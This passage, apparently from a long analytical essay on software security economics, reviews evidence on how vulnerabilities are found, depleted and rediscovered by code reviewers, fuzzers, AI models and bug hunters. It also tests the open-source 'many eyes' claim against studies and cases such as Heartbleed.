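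Majumdar and Chavan describe their parameters as illustrative and did not estimate them from attacks. They also assume that the attacker can see how good the defense is before deciding, so a company that finds and repairs flaws quickly but in secret may deter nobody. For an attacker like Paddy, who would get the full value of his list, V, on the first visit, the condition becomes m ≥ Vr/c_A, which no longer includes the repair rate.

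## Experiments with code reviewers and fuzzers

The race models use discovery rates that their designers chose for illustration. Researchers can measure such rates by searching software whose flaws they already know, or by varying the amount of searching and counting what they find.

### Developers reading code

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. It had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, including SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in ordinary input. None of the developers found all seven, and those with more experience were not necessarily better reviewers. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so they may have found more partly because they were more willing to report anything suspicious.

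The reviewers can't have been very thorough. If each of the 30 had had an independent 75% chance of catching each flaw, there would have been only about a 1% chance that every reviewer would miss at least one.

Suppose a program has seven flaws and each reviewer has a one-in-three chance of catching each of them. A single reviewer then has a 94% chance of finding at least one flaw, which is all an attacker needs, but a defender needs 13 reviewers for a 95% chance of finding all seven. If one of the flaws is so obscure that only one reviewer in 20 notices it, the defender needs 59. The size of the team depends almost entirely on the hardest flaw, and 30 participants are barely enough to measure how hard that flaw is to find.

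A later experiment tested reviewers on improper input validation, in which a program accepts data without checking it properly. Reviewers found the flaw more easily when a way to attack it was visible in the code. Many who missed it found it after the experimenters warned them it was there, but 60 participants still could not. The calculation above counts each extra reviewer as an independent chance of finding a flaw, but adding more reviewers like those 60 would help little.

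### Fuzzers with more machines

A fuzzer is a tool that feeds a program great numbers of generated inputs and watches for failures. Researchers can run one for years of machine time and repeat every trial, which they can't do with developers. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. (This is Marcel Böhme, who studies software testing, not the Rainer Böhme who modeled the iterated weakest link.)

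Twenty-five of the programs each had a known vulnerability, so it was possible to count how many the fuzzer exposed. In eight-minute runs, the fuzzer exposed roughly one more vulnerability each time the number of machines doubled. It exposed one vulnerability within 20 seconds in every single-machine run, and it never exposed two of the others.

Finding the same flaws sooner took far fewer extra machines than finding new ones. Böhme and Falk calculated that using 512 machines instead of one would cut the time needed from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute. But their method built in this result, because they divided the times recorded for single fuzzers by 512, as if the machines shared each discovery instantly. When they actually ran 32 fuzzers side by side without sharing, the extra machines helped much less.

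Böhme and Falk measured how discoveries grow with time and found that they grow logarithmically. The K/t law also predicts this, with about K ln t flaws found by time t. Böhme and Falk give the same reason for the pattern, that flaws differ widely in rarity. The pattern disappears if all flaws are equally easy to find or if only one is left.

Böhme and Falk illustrate the law with an example in which Google fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines until it stops finding bugs. Google then uses 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five more critical bugs and fixes them. They estimate that an attacker with 5 million machines would have at most about a 15% chance of finding another within a month.

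That is too low by their own law. The 15% appears to be the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of 100, the fraction of a hundredfold increase that one doubling represents. It still has to be multiplied by five, because the hundredfold increase found five bugs. The figure also assumes that the attacker's search repeats all of the defender's finds before reaching anything new, which two random searches would not do. The earlier formula for the flaws that only the attacker finds, K × ln(1 + a/d), corrects both problems. With K at about 1.08, so that Google's hundredfold increase finds five bugs, it gives:

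| Attacker's machines, for one month | Critical bugs found on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 250,000 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 2.5 million | 0.75 | 53% |
| 5 million | 1.2 | 69% |
| 250 million | 5.0 | 99% |

An attacker with a hundredth of Google's machines has little chance of finding a bug that Google missed, so heavy fuzzing protects against small attackers who use the same fuzzer. An attacker with as many machines as Google has better than even odds. Google must multiply its total effort by about 2.5 for each further bug it wants to remove.

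These numbers extrapolate the law far beyond the data. Böhme and Falk's vulnerability counts cover the equivalent of about four hours on one machine, and Google's month in the example is some 400 million times as long. In a separate test, returns on three of the six programs fell off faster than a logarithmic curve would predict. For most of the programs, the experimenters discarded the projects' own test inputs, because with them the fuzzer stopped making progress almost at once. The experiment therefore measures returns on software that nobody has fuzzed before, which are probably better than returns on software like Google's.

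Commenting on the results, Cornelius Aschermann objected that the difficulty of finding a bug isn't fixed. A fuzzer that knows the grammar of its inputs can reach more code with a fraction of the computing, so an attacker with a better fuzzer would have better odds than the table shows. Another commenter concluded that it is worth fuzzing everything a little. In *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, teams of human bug hunters were likewise more effective when they searched broadly before searching in depth.

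### Counting what has turned up only once

A defender whose fuzzer has stopped finding flaws would like to know how likely the next test is to reveal one. In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme took an answer from ecology, where biologists face the same problem with species they have not yet seen. In software, a species can be any behavior that testers can tell apart, such as a path through the code or a particular crash. If n tests have revealed f₁ species exactly once, the chance that the next test reveals a new species is about

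f₁/n.

This is the Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

If a fuzzer has tried 1,000 inputs, which followed 40 different paths, five of them only once, the chance that the next input follows a new path is about 5/1,000, or 0.5%. This estimate treats each input in turn as if it had come after the other 999. Only the five inputs whose paths occurred once would then have followed a new path. Dividing all 40 paths by 1,000 would give 4%, which is far too high because most of the paths turned up early, when almost any path was new.

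An input that exposes a new flaw also reveals a new species, so the estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next input finds a flaw. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that this works even if no test has yet exposed an error. In one of Böhme's examples, the bound fell from 7 in a million after 12 hours to 0.8 in a million after a day. At that lower rate, a fuzzer that tries 1,000 inputs a second would still find a new species about every 21 minutes.

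The estimate can fail if the next input comes from a different source than the earlier ones. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new code and vary them, so the likely inputs change during the campaign. An attacker who has read the code doesn't choose inputs at random, and may go straight to a flaw that a fuzzer would hit once in a trillion tries. The estimate can also leave out flaws that don't crash the program, such as showing a private file to the wrong person, because the fuzzer may record nothing unusual.

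### Repeating and enlarging AI searches

A language model can give a different answer each time it reads the same code, so testers can run it repeatedly, somewhat like a fuzzer. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, security researcher Heelan (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model the same 3,300 lines of Linux code 100 times. The code contained a vulnerability he had already found by hand. The model reported it in eight runs, so about 36 runs would give a 95% chance of finding it. With 12,000 lines, the model found it in only one of 100 runs. At that rate, a 95% chance would require about 300 runs, though a single success is too little for a firm estimate. In the 12,000-line runs, the model also reported a similar flaw that Heelan had not known about.

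Models have improved a lot since then. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran each of 24 combinations of a model and its supporting software twice on a real program that relays requests to language models. Together, the 48 runs found 265 security flaws that survived a largely automated review, but the total number of flaws in the program is unknown.

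GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI, found the most flaws of any model. It averaged about 121 per run and found 160 across two runs, so about 82 turned up both times. If all the flaws it could find were equally easy to find, that overlap would imply a total of about 180, and a third run would add only about a dozen. But the other models found 105 flaws that GLM-5.3 missed, so repeating one model's search is a poor guide to what a different model would find. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) likewise found that different tools caught different known flaws, and that they raised many false alarms.

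Only 38 of the 265 flaws were found by just one of the 24 models, an average of 1.6 per model. By the reasoning behind the Good-Turing estimate, a 25th similar model would find one or two new flaws. This is encouraging for a defender who can afford to use many models, but the estimate doesn't predict what an attacker with a much better model would find.

Google's small Gemma-4-31B found 21 flaws per run for about 22 cents. At the prices Galea Curmi and Wilde report, all 48 runs cost about $2,600. A defender who wants everything these models can find pays about 12,000 times as much as an attacker who settles for the first few flaws. Still, $2,600 is a small sum for a company, and checking and repairing 265 flaws would cost far more.

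Giving a single search more time or money has had mixed results. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?*, took ten known flaws that six AI systems had all missed and tried again with three times the time and ten times the money. They scheduled 160 attempts, some with newer models, but the providers' safeguards blocked 21 of them. Eight succeeded, and five of those stayed within the old limits, so at most three needed the larger budget. These flaws were unusually hard. On a broader set, *AgentXploit* (2026) reports that letting OpenAI's Codex process four times as much text raised its success rate from 38.4% to 45.8%. With a similar limit, a system designed for the task reached 59.3%. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a much larger budget made almost no difference for one model on a set of hacking exercises.

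The software around a model can matter more than the budget. Lu and Chen (2026), in *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, put the same model into different agents, which are programs that let it run tools and act on the results. One agent crashed all ten test programs for $8.58, while another crashed only five for $49.34. They ran each combination once, so luck may account for part of the gap. Better instructions can also raise the cost. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's tests, a more detailed prompt increased the number of flaws the older GLM-5.1 found per run from about 30 to 71, and the cost from $13 to $71. The additional flaws cost about $1.40 each, compared with 44 cents for the original ones.

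*Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) varied the number of flaws per file instead of the effort. Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, found 91% of the flaws in C files that had one each, 55% in files with three and 44% in files with five. When a file had nine, the models tested typically found only three or four. The formula for the chance that at least one flaw survives, 1 − (1 − p)^n, assumes that the miss rate p does not depend on the number of flaws n, but in these tests p rose steeply with n. An attacker can use a model that stops after finding a few flaws, but a defender has to repair those flaws and search again.

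### Known flaws and small programs

Tests that use real flaws include only those somebody has already found. The rarest are missing, so the share that a reviewer or model catches probably overstates the share it would catch of all the flaws in a real program. Models may also recognize published flaws from their training data, so Yang and colleagues disguised the software in their tests. When they restored the names and version numbers for 20 of the flaws, the success rate rose from 21% to 41%. For Copyparty, a file-sharing program, it rose from two of 12 attempts to all 12.

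Tests of this kind can also make attackers look weaker than they are, because they often count only the flaw the experimenters had in mind, while an attacker could use any flaw that served their purpose. In one of Yang and colleagues' trials, GPT-5.4 reported four real defects in the code-hosting program Gitea, but the trial counted as a failure because none of them was the target.

Experiments on small programs leave out the problem of deciding where to look for vulnerabilities. The hired developers could read the whole web application, and Lu and Chen told their agents where to enter each program. In a program the size of Windows 2000, a defender also has to guess which parts an attacker will search.

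Planting new flaws avoids the problem of memory, but it means the experimenters decide how rare each flaw is, and the result in every model of depletion depends on that rarity. How rare real flaws are can only be measured from flaws that programmers made by accident.

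## What vulnerability records show about depletion and rediscovery

Vulnerability records offer two ways to judge how rare real flaws are. If a program has few flaws, or easy ones, discoveries should slow as people fix them, and separate searchers should often find the same flaw.

### Whether discoveries slow down

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), looked for a slowdown in the discovery of flaws using ICAT, a database of published vulnerabilities run by the US standards agency NIST. He took one release each of Windows NT, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux, with between 39 and 111 flaws per release, and counted how many became known in each quarter after release. Neither a straight line nor an exponential curve fitted to the counts showed a significant decline. He also applied the Laplace test, which checks whether events arrive evenly or bunch toward one end of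 a period. It showed a decline only at the very end of each record, where the data were least complete.

He then grouped flaws by the year in which programmers introduced them. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. The most favorable estimate he could produce, which pooled all 1,391 flaws and ignored biases that exaggerate depletion, was a half-life of about 2.5 years. He couldn't rule out that there was no depletion at all.

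ICAT did not record when a flaw entered the code, so Rescorla used the release date of the earliest version listed as affected. People who report flaws often test only recent versions, which makes the flaws look younger than they are. Rescorla also had no measure of how hard people were searching. If effort grows as fast as the remaining flaws become harder to find, the discovery rate stays level even though the program is getting safer. This is a real possibility because Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes at Mozilla rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes.

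Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), answered Rescorla with better data on a single operating system. They chose OpenBSD, whose developers had long put security first, because if flaws were not running out there, they probably weren't running out anywhere. They traced 140 flaws, reported between May 1998 and November 2005, through the source code history to the release that introduced each one. Of these, 87 were present in the first release they studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and the Laplace test showed a significant decline by the end of the sixth year. Even so, half of the old flaws they knew about took more than 2.6 years to be reported.

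This study didn't measure effort either, so some of the decline may have occurred because people lost interest in old code. Ozment and Schechter also merged closely related reports, and counted a patch that fixed several flaws in outside software as one flaw. They acknowledged that counting such patches this way could make depletion look faster than it was.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Under the K/t law, if people search at a steady rate, the discovery rate for a program already tested for ten years will fall only 23% over the next three. Rescorla had about three years of data for FreeBSD and Red Hat, with 39 and 51 flaws, which is far too little to detect such a change. But his records for Windows NT and Solaris covered almost seven years, so a short record can't explain why they showed no decline. Search effort may have grown faster on those two systems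 than on OpenBSD.

Ozment and Schechter tried seven reliability models, and only a logarithmic one fitted well. In that model, discoveries slow down much as they do under K/t. Its estimated time between discoveries of old flaws rose from 20 days at the start of the study to 42 days at the end, which is what K/t would predict for code that had already had about seven years of testing. Ozment and Schechter also report, from the same model, that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws. That figure deserves little weight, because a logarithmic curve never levels off and so implies no final total.

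Forecasts of how many flaws remain have been inaccurate. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, examined 39 flaws found in OpenBSD 2.2 by May 2000. One model estimated that about four more remained, and another estimated eleven. A later study, which drew on more databases, listed about 60 flaws that predated the next release, version 2.3, and were found after May 2000.

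In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added 1,630 Firefox flaws from 2011 to 2020. In both programs, known flaws per line of code generally fell from release to release, though newly written code was not clearly safer than before. Part of this fall would appear in any such record, because the newest releases contain flaws that nobody has found yet. The record ends in 2020, so it omits flaws found later, such as any old ones that Mozilla found with AI in 2026.

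The median flaw in that study lasted 477 days in OpenBSD and 308 days in Firefox before a patch appeared. These lifetimes are much shorter than the 2.6 years in *Milk or Wine*, partly because Shi and colleagues counted from the most recent change to any line that the patch altered, which can be long after the original mistake. OpenBSD still provides the best evidence for depletion, and that evidence supports a slow decline over many years rather than an approaching end.

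### The quiet period after a release

Reliability growth models predict that discoveries come fastest just after a release, when the easy flaws are still there. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, found the opposite in 700 releases of 38 popular programs. In 62% of releases, the time from release to the first published exploitable flaw was longer than the time from the first such flaw to the second. The median time to the first flaw was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first interval to the second was 1.54. If flaws had appeared at a constant rate, the first interval would have been longer in only half of releases, and the median ratio would have been 1.

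Clark and colleagues call this a honeymoon and attribute it to unfamiliarity, since attackers need time to learn a new program. Releases that reused more old code had shorter honeymoons, as this explanation predicts. The median honeymoon was 115 days for open-source releases and 98 days for closed-source ones, so access to the source did not shorten it.

Publication delays could produce much the same pattern. Suppose searchers find a flaw every 60 days on average, and each takes another 50 days to become public while the vendor prepares a patch. The first flaw then becomes public after 110 days on average, but the second follows only 60 days later. With such delays, reused code would have a shorter quiet period because people may have found and reported some of its flaws before the new release came out.

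The 700 releases are also not independent tests, because one flaw in shared code can be the first published flaw for several versions of a program. The quiet period in publication dates is probably real, but it is weaker evidence that a new release is hard to attack, since an attacker who finds a flaw in the first week has no reason to publish it.

### Why rediscovery decides what a fix is worth

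Suppose a researcher is the first person to find a flaw. If she reports it, the vendor publishes a fix, and attackers use the information to break into machines that haven't installed it. Call the harm from these attacks C_pub. If she keeps quiet, there is a probability p that an attacker finds the flaw independently. He then uses it in secret, causing harm C_priv, until somebody notices and the vendor has to publish a fix anyway. Rescorla concluded that reporting reduces the expected harm only if

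p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If the chance that attackers will rediscover a flaw is 10%, fixing it reduces harm only if secret attacks would do more than nine times as much harm as public ones. At 50%, secret attacks would only have to do more harm than public ones. Rescorla thought they usually did less, because an attacker who uses a secret flaw often will eventually hit a machine whose owner is watching. He also argued that without depletion the chance of rediscovery would be close to zero, in which case fixing the flaw does more harm than leaving it alone.

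He also considered the case in which attackers eventually find every flaw. Reporting then looks better, but later harm still counts for less than harm today. Using his 2.5-year estimate of depletion and discounting future harm by 3% a year, he calculated that reporting is worthwhile only if the total harm is at least 12% greater when an attacker finds the flaw first. At a discount rate of 12%, the threshold rises to 52%. He doubted that either difference was likely.

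The calculation is sound given its assumptions, but C_pub depends heavily on how fast people install patches. Rescorla noted that automatic updates would strengthen the case for reporting. He also limited his argument to routine flaws of known types, and accepted that research into new types of flaw, or automatic ways of finding them, might well be worthwhile.

His link between depletion and rediscovery is less secure. He assumed that every remaining flaw is equally likely to be the next one found, so that slow depletion implies rare rediscovery. In practice, easier flaws tend to turn up first, and what one person found easily, another may find too. Under the K/t law, a flaw that turns up after t years of testing has a chance of

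s/(t + s)

of turning up again within the next s years, if others keep searching at the same rate and nobody fixes it. After ten years of testing, that is 9% in the following year and 50% in the following ten. A program can therefore show almost no visible depletion and still have a rediscovery rate that matters.

### Estimates of the rate

Ozment used Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 to make one of the first estimates of how often flaws are independently rediscovered. Microsoft credited outside finders for 182 flaws, and Ozment confirmed that 14 of these (7.7%) had each been found independently by two or three people. The true rate was probably higher, because a second finder could be counted only if they reported the flaw before the patch came out, and Microsoft may not have credited everyone who did.

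Finifter and colleagues later estimated a rediscovery rate of 4.6% for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, and a similar rate for Firefox, but both estimates came from small samples. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris assembled more than 2,600 flaws and found that independent parties had reported 12.7% of them more than once. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

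Those figures come from a revision. After the first version appeared in July 2017, CyberSecPolitics (2017), a security policy blog, complained that the data did not support the paper's claims. Herr and colleagues then checked the records by hand and found that many of the Chrome duplicates were automatic reports from Google's own fuzzers or several reports from the same person. Removing them lowered the rate, though not enough to change the main conclusion. The July version had suggested that up to one-third of all zero-days detected in use each year might be flaws that the US government already knew about and kept secret. The revision dropped the section on intelligence agencies' flaws.

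RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) examined flaws that their finders had kept secret, and estimated that about 5% were rediscovered within a year. CyberSecPolitics said this matched the experience of people who look for vulnerabilities. Flashpoint, a security company, said the estimate was too low and objected that nobody could check it because RAND had used a closed data set.

| Estimate | Flaws | Second finds counted | Rate |
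|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft flaws with credited finders | Reports before the patch | 7.7% |
| Herr and colleagues | Mostly browser and Android flaws | Duplicate reports to the vendor or project | 12.7% |
| RAND | Flaws kept secret by their finders | Finds by outsiders within a year | About 5% |

RAND's lower rate is compatible with the higher ones because the rates measure different things. Duplicate reports mostly arrive before a patch, often within weeks, while RAND's period was a year. The flaws also differ, because many people search browsers for the same rewards and report flaws that are easy to find as well as harder ones, whereas anyone who keeps a flaw secret for later use has reason to prefer one that others are unlikely to find.

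None of these figures is the p in Rescorla's formula, which covers the whole time that people use the software. If 5% of secret flaws become known to someone else each year, 40% will have become known after ten years. With p at 40%, secret attacks would need to do 1.5 times as much harm as public ones to justify a fix, compared with 19 times if p were 5%.

### What the Chromium and Firefox records show

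Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) conducted the largest study of rediscovery, *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*. They collected 25,358 valid security reports on Chromium from 2008 to 2022 and 6,066 on Firefox from 2012 to 2022. They counted a duplicate report as a rediscovery only if it came from a different person, and they separated flaws in stable releases, which the public uses, from flaws in development releases, which mainly testers use.

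| | Outside reporters | Average days to patch | Flaws rediscovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, stable | 1,297 | 81 | 8.63% |
| Chromium, development | 198 | 12 | 4.26% |
| Firefox, stable | 413 | 74 | 9.27% |
| Firefox, development | 285 | 103 | 12.37% |

The rediscovery rates largely follow the time to patch, because a flaw that stays open longer gives a second person more time to report it. To correct for this, Atefi and colleagues calculated the weekly chance of rediscovery among flaws still unpatched. That chance was higher in development releases, even though fewer outsiders reported flaws in them. They conclude that testers remove many of the easy flaws before the public gets the software. This evidence of depletion doesn't depend on a trend over many years, although the number of reporters is only a rough measure of effort.

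Rediscovery was most likely soon after the first report. For Chromium, the fitted daily chance of rediscovering an unpatched flaw falls from about 1% on the first day to 0.09% on the 30th and 0.04% on the 100th. Firefox follows a similar curve. After the quick early decline, the daily chance is small but changes little. Herr and colleagues had likewise found that more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month, but they did not correct for patching.

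Atefi and colleagues attribute the early decline to a limited pool of flaws that are quick to find. That can't be the whole explanation, because an easy flaw that remains unpatched should be as easy to find in the tenth week as in the first. A mixture of easy and hard flaws would produce a decline only if developers also patched the easy ones sooner. Something such as new code, a new tool or news of a related flaw may instead lead several people to the same flaw at about the same time. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years before a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other.

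They found no sign in either program's rules that hunters could earn larger rewards by saving up flaws in development releases until the stable version came out. They also suggested, but did not test, that people may find flaws soon after programmers introduce them.

If discoveries cluster in this way, leaving a flaw unpatched is most dangerous in the first few weeks after someone finds it. A vendor that waits three months to patch will have been exposed to most of the early rediscoveries. A flaw that has stayed secret for a year may well stay secret for another.

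### Which flaws defenders find and attackers use

Rediscovery by other friendly researchers is only a proxy for discovery by attackers, and different groups find different flaws. In Chromium, Google's staff and tools most often reported reads or writes outside allocated memory, while outsiders most often reported the use of memory that had already been freed. Stable releases accounted for 79% of outsiders' Chromium reports but only half of the internal ones. In both browsers, the flaws reported by the two groups differed significantly in severity, component and programming language.

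Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had exploited, or about one in 580 of the distinct flaws reported in Chromium and one in 270 in Firefox. All 37 Chromium flaws affected stable releases, and 71% were of high severity, compared with 45% of the flaws that outsiders reported. In Firefox, 63% of the exploited flaws were critical, compared with 26% of those that outsiders reported. Attackers most often used flaws in XPConnect, a component that connects JavaScript to the browser's internal code, where outsiders seldom reported flaws.

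The study recommends steering bug hunters toward the kinds of flaws that attackers exploit. That seems sensible for a neglected component such as XPConnect, though 18 cases are few to base a policy on. The differences in severity and release are weaker evidence that attackers and bug hunters find different flaws. Attackers have little use for a minor flaw, or for one in a version that hardly anyone runs, so they may find many of the same flaws as bug hunters and exploit only the valuable ones.

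The number of exploited flaws depends on how researchers count them. For *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021), Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues searched Chromium's records for phrases such as "zero day" and "exploited in the wild" and counted 170 exploited flaws. Two years later, largely the same team started from CISA's catalog of exploited flaws, extended the search through comments in the records, and found 37, even though the later data covered more reports.

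Neither count can measure how many fixes prevented an attack. If a vendor fixes a flaw before any attacker finds it, the record contains no exploitation, whether or not an attacker would eventually have found it. A low count of exploited flaws could therefore mean either that the fixes were very effective or that most of them were unnecessary.

Records of duplicate reports are also incomplete. Bounty programs usually don't pay for duplicates, so a hunter who suspects that someone else has already reported a flaw has little reason to write it up. Attackers don't report the flaws they find. Recorded rates therefore understate how often anyone rediscovers a flaw. They could still overstate how often attackers do, because some duplicates come from researchers who would never have misused the flaw.

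### Searching with the same AI models

In 2005 Ozment listed the use of similar tools as an obvious reason for two people to find the same flaw. Many people now search with the same few AI models, so rediscovery should have become more common. The Chromium and Firefox records can't confirm this because they end in September 2022, and no comparable count appears to cover 2025 or 2026. The records do provide a baseline for later comparison. Duplicates averaged about 18% a year in Chromium, with a standard deviation of nearly 5 percentage points, so a rise of a few points would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

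Indirect evidence suggests that rediscovery has become much more common, at least among people who use the same model. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's two runs of GLM-5.3, each run found about two thirds of the flaws that the other found. In 2026 OpenAI's Codex Security tool independently identified vulnerable code matching four of six flaws that the developers of dnsmasq, a common networking program, later fixed. Both proportions are many times the rate in any of the older records, but neither case is a fair sample, because the two GLM-5.3 runs searched the same code with the same instructions and the dnsmasq figure omits any flaws that only the tool found.

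An attacker with a different model would find fewer of the same flaws as the defender. But if p reached two thirds, secret attacks would need to do only half as much harm as public ones for a fix to be worthwhile by Rescorla's formula. AI could also increase the harm from public attacks by helping attackers turn a published patch into a working exploit before people install it. The case for finding and fixing flaws would then depend less on whether attackers would have found them and more on how quickly people install patches.

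## Tests of the many-eyes claim in open-source software

A patch can help only after a defender has found the flaw, and supporters of open-source software believe that publishing the code makes this much more likely. In his 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Eric Raymond wrote, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He called this Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. The chapter containing the claim, *Release Early, Release Often*, also gives a longer version, which says that with enough beta testers and fellow developers, somebody will quickly pin down almost any problem and the fix will be obvious to someone.

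### Four claims in one

Raymond was thinking at least as much of people who run software as of people who read its code. Each user stresses a program differently and brings different tools to a problem, so a bug that baffles its author may be easy for someone else. This is a good argument about crashes, which users notice, but ordinary use seldom exposes a vulnerability.

Others soon applied the claim to security anyway. Microsoft's *Linus's law aka many eyes make all bugs shallow* (2006) quotes a paper that Red Hat commissioned. According to that paper, software is more secure when people can inspect the code and share it with experts.

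The security version of the many-eyes claim is that more people can look at the code, that more people do look, that those who look find security flaws, and that those who find flaws get them fixed. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a textbook, asks about the second and third of these claims, namely how many people will look at the code and how many of them are clever and experienced enough to find its bugs.

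Raymond's evidence was that Linux worked. If the many-eyes claim were false, he argued, a system so complex, with so many contributors, should at some point have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs. The blog post *Linus's Bystanders* replies that by 2006 Linux developers seemed to be adding bugs faster than they fixed them. Even a stable system can be insecure. The Copy Fail vulnerability stayed in the kernel for almost nine years without making it less reliable.

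### Files that many people edit

Meneely and Williams (2009) tested the claim on the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. They had described most of the data in *Evaluating a Suite of Developer Activity Metrics as Measures of Security Vulnerabilities* (2008). For each source file, they counted the developers who had committed changes to it in roughly the 15 months before the release, then checked whether the file later had to be patched for a vulnerability. Files with nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to be vulnerable as the others.

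In a replication, *Strengthening the empirical analysis*, they added 18 months of kernel vulnerabilities and two more programs, the PHP programming language and the network analyzer Wireshark. Meneely, in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (2011), gives the combined results:

| | Developers | Files studied | Vulnerable files | Developers per vulnerable file | Developers per other file |
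|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 557 | 10,454 | 284 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| PHP | 84 | 776 | 44 | 6 | 1 |
| Wireshark | 19 | 2,541 | 67 | 6 | 3 |

In the larger kernel data set, 44.4% of the files with nine or more developers were vulnerable, compared with about 2.5% of the rest. (Meneely gives 2.9% for the rest, but that is higher than the rate for all files.) Only about 60 files had that many developers, and they accounted for less than a tenth of the vulnerable files.

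Meneely suggests that having too many developers edit a file may make the code worse. That may be so, but the data provide little evidence about Raymond's claim, because they count the people who edited a file rather than those who reviewed it. The count leaves out anyone who read a whole file and found nothing wrong, but includes anyone who changed one line and ignored the rest. Files with many developers also change more often. The vulnerable kernel files averaged 14.2 changes each and the others 4.0, and every change is a chance to add a flaw. Finally, a file counts as vulnerable only if somebody found a flaw in it. If files with many developers get more scrutiny, they will have more known flaws, as Raymond would expect.

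A later study of the Chromium browser counted reviewers instead of editors. It covered 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities found after release. Files with more reviewers were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers controlled for file size. But files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously worked on reviews that fixed vulnerabilities.

The first result may only mean that projects assign more reviewers to risky code. The second is harder to explain that way, because projects probably also assign their most experienced reviewers to risky code, which would make experience look less useful than it is. In the experiment with 30 hired developers, more experienced programmers weren't necessarily better at finding flaws. Experience with vulnerabilities in particular may be what matters.

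### Open and closed products compared

Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, compared 17 widely used products, eight open and nine closed, that did similar jobs. He took their published vulnerabilities from the US national database, as it stood in January 2009, and looked up by hand which ones the vendors had patched. Four of his pairs show how little pattern there was:

| Closed and open product | Days between published flaws, closed | Days, open | Flaws left unpatched, closed | Unpatched, open |
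|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer 7 and Firefox 2 | 13 | 5 | 66% | 20% |
| Outlook Express 6 and Thunderbird 1 | 121 | 14 | 65% | 5% |
| Microsoft's IIS 5 and Apache 2 (web servers) | 41 | 41 | 48% | 26% |
| Microsoft Office 2003 and OpenOffice 2 | 19 | 63 | 4% | 21% |

The rate of published flaws depends partly on how hard people search, as in Rescorla's data, and the many-eyes claim predicts more searching in open programs. Schryen warned that a program's popularity and size also affect the rate, but he lacked reliable figures for either. Vendors' disclosure habits affect it too, since a company can quietly fix a flaw that its own staff found, while an open project makes its fixes in public.

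Schryen also compared the severity of the flaws. In the typical closed product, 46% were highly severe, compared with 30% in the typical open one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). He concluded that the vendor's policy matters more than whether the code is open.

That conclusion is plausible, but with 17 products the test could have detected only a large difference, so it can't confirm Anderson's theorem that open and closed systems are equivalent. The typical closed product had 30.4% of its flaws unpatched, compared with 17.6% for the typical open product, but six of the nine closed products came from Microsoft. Microsoft's products ranged from 4% to 66%, while the open products ranged from 5% to 26%. Schryen suggests that open development may prevent the worst neglect. The figures are consistent with that, but they might equally reflect which flaws Microsoft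 considered worth fixing at the time.

Delio (2004) reported that five Stanford researchers had found 985 bugs in the Linux kernel's 5.7 million lines of code, a rate well below the average for commercial software. The comparison is fair only if someone counted the commercial bugs in the same way, which outsiders can't do without the source code.

### Heartbleed, Log4Shell and xz

Heartbleed was a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library. It was in a feature that lets one computer check that its connection to another still works by sending a short message and asking for it back. The sender states the message's length, and OpenSSL didn't check that this was correct. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever lay next to them in the server's memory, sometimes including passwords or secret keys. OpenSSL released the faulty code in March 2012, and the public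 learned of the flaw in April 2014.

Anyone could have read that code during those two years. OpenSSL had only one full-time developer, and the project member who reviewed the code before release missed the error. Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, later asked why such damaging flaws were turning up in open-source code if Linus's Law was true. "In these cases the eyeballs weren't really looking," he said, according to Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* (2015).

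OpenSSL did have too few reviewers, but that is a weak defense of Linus's law, because if every surviving flaw is blamed on too few reviewers, no flaw can count against the law. The law can be tested only if someone specifies in advance how many reviewers are enough.

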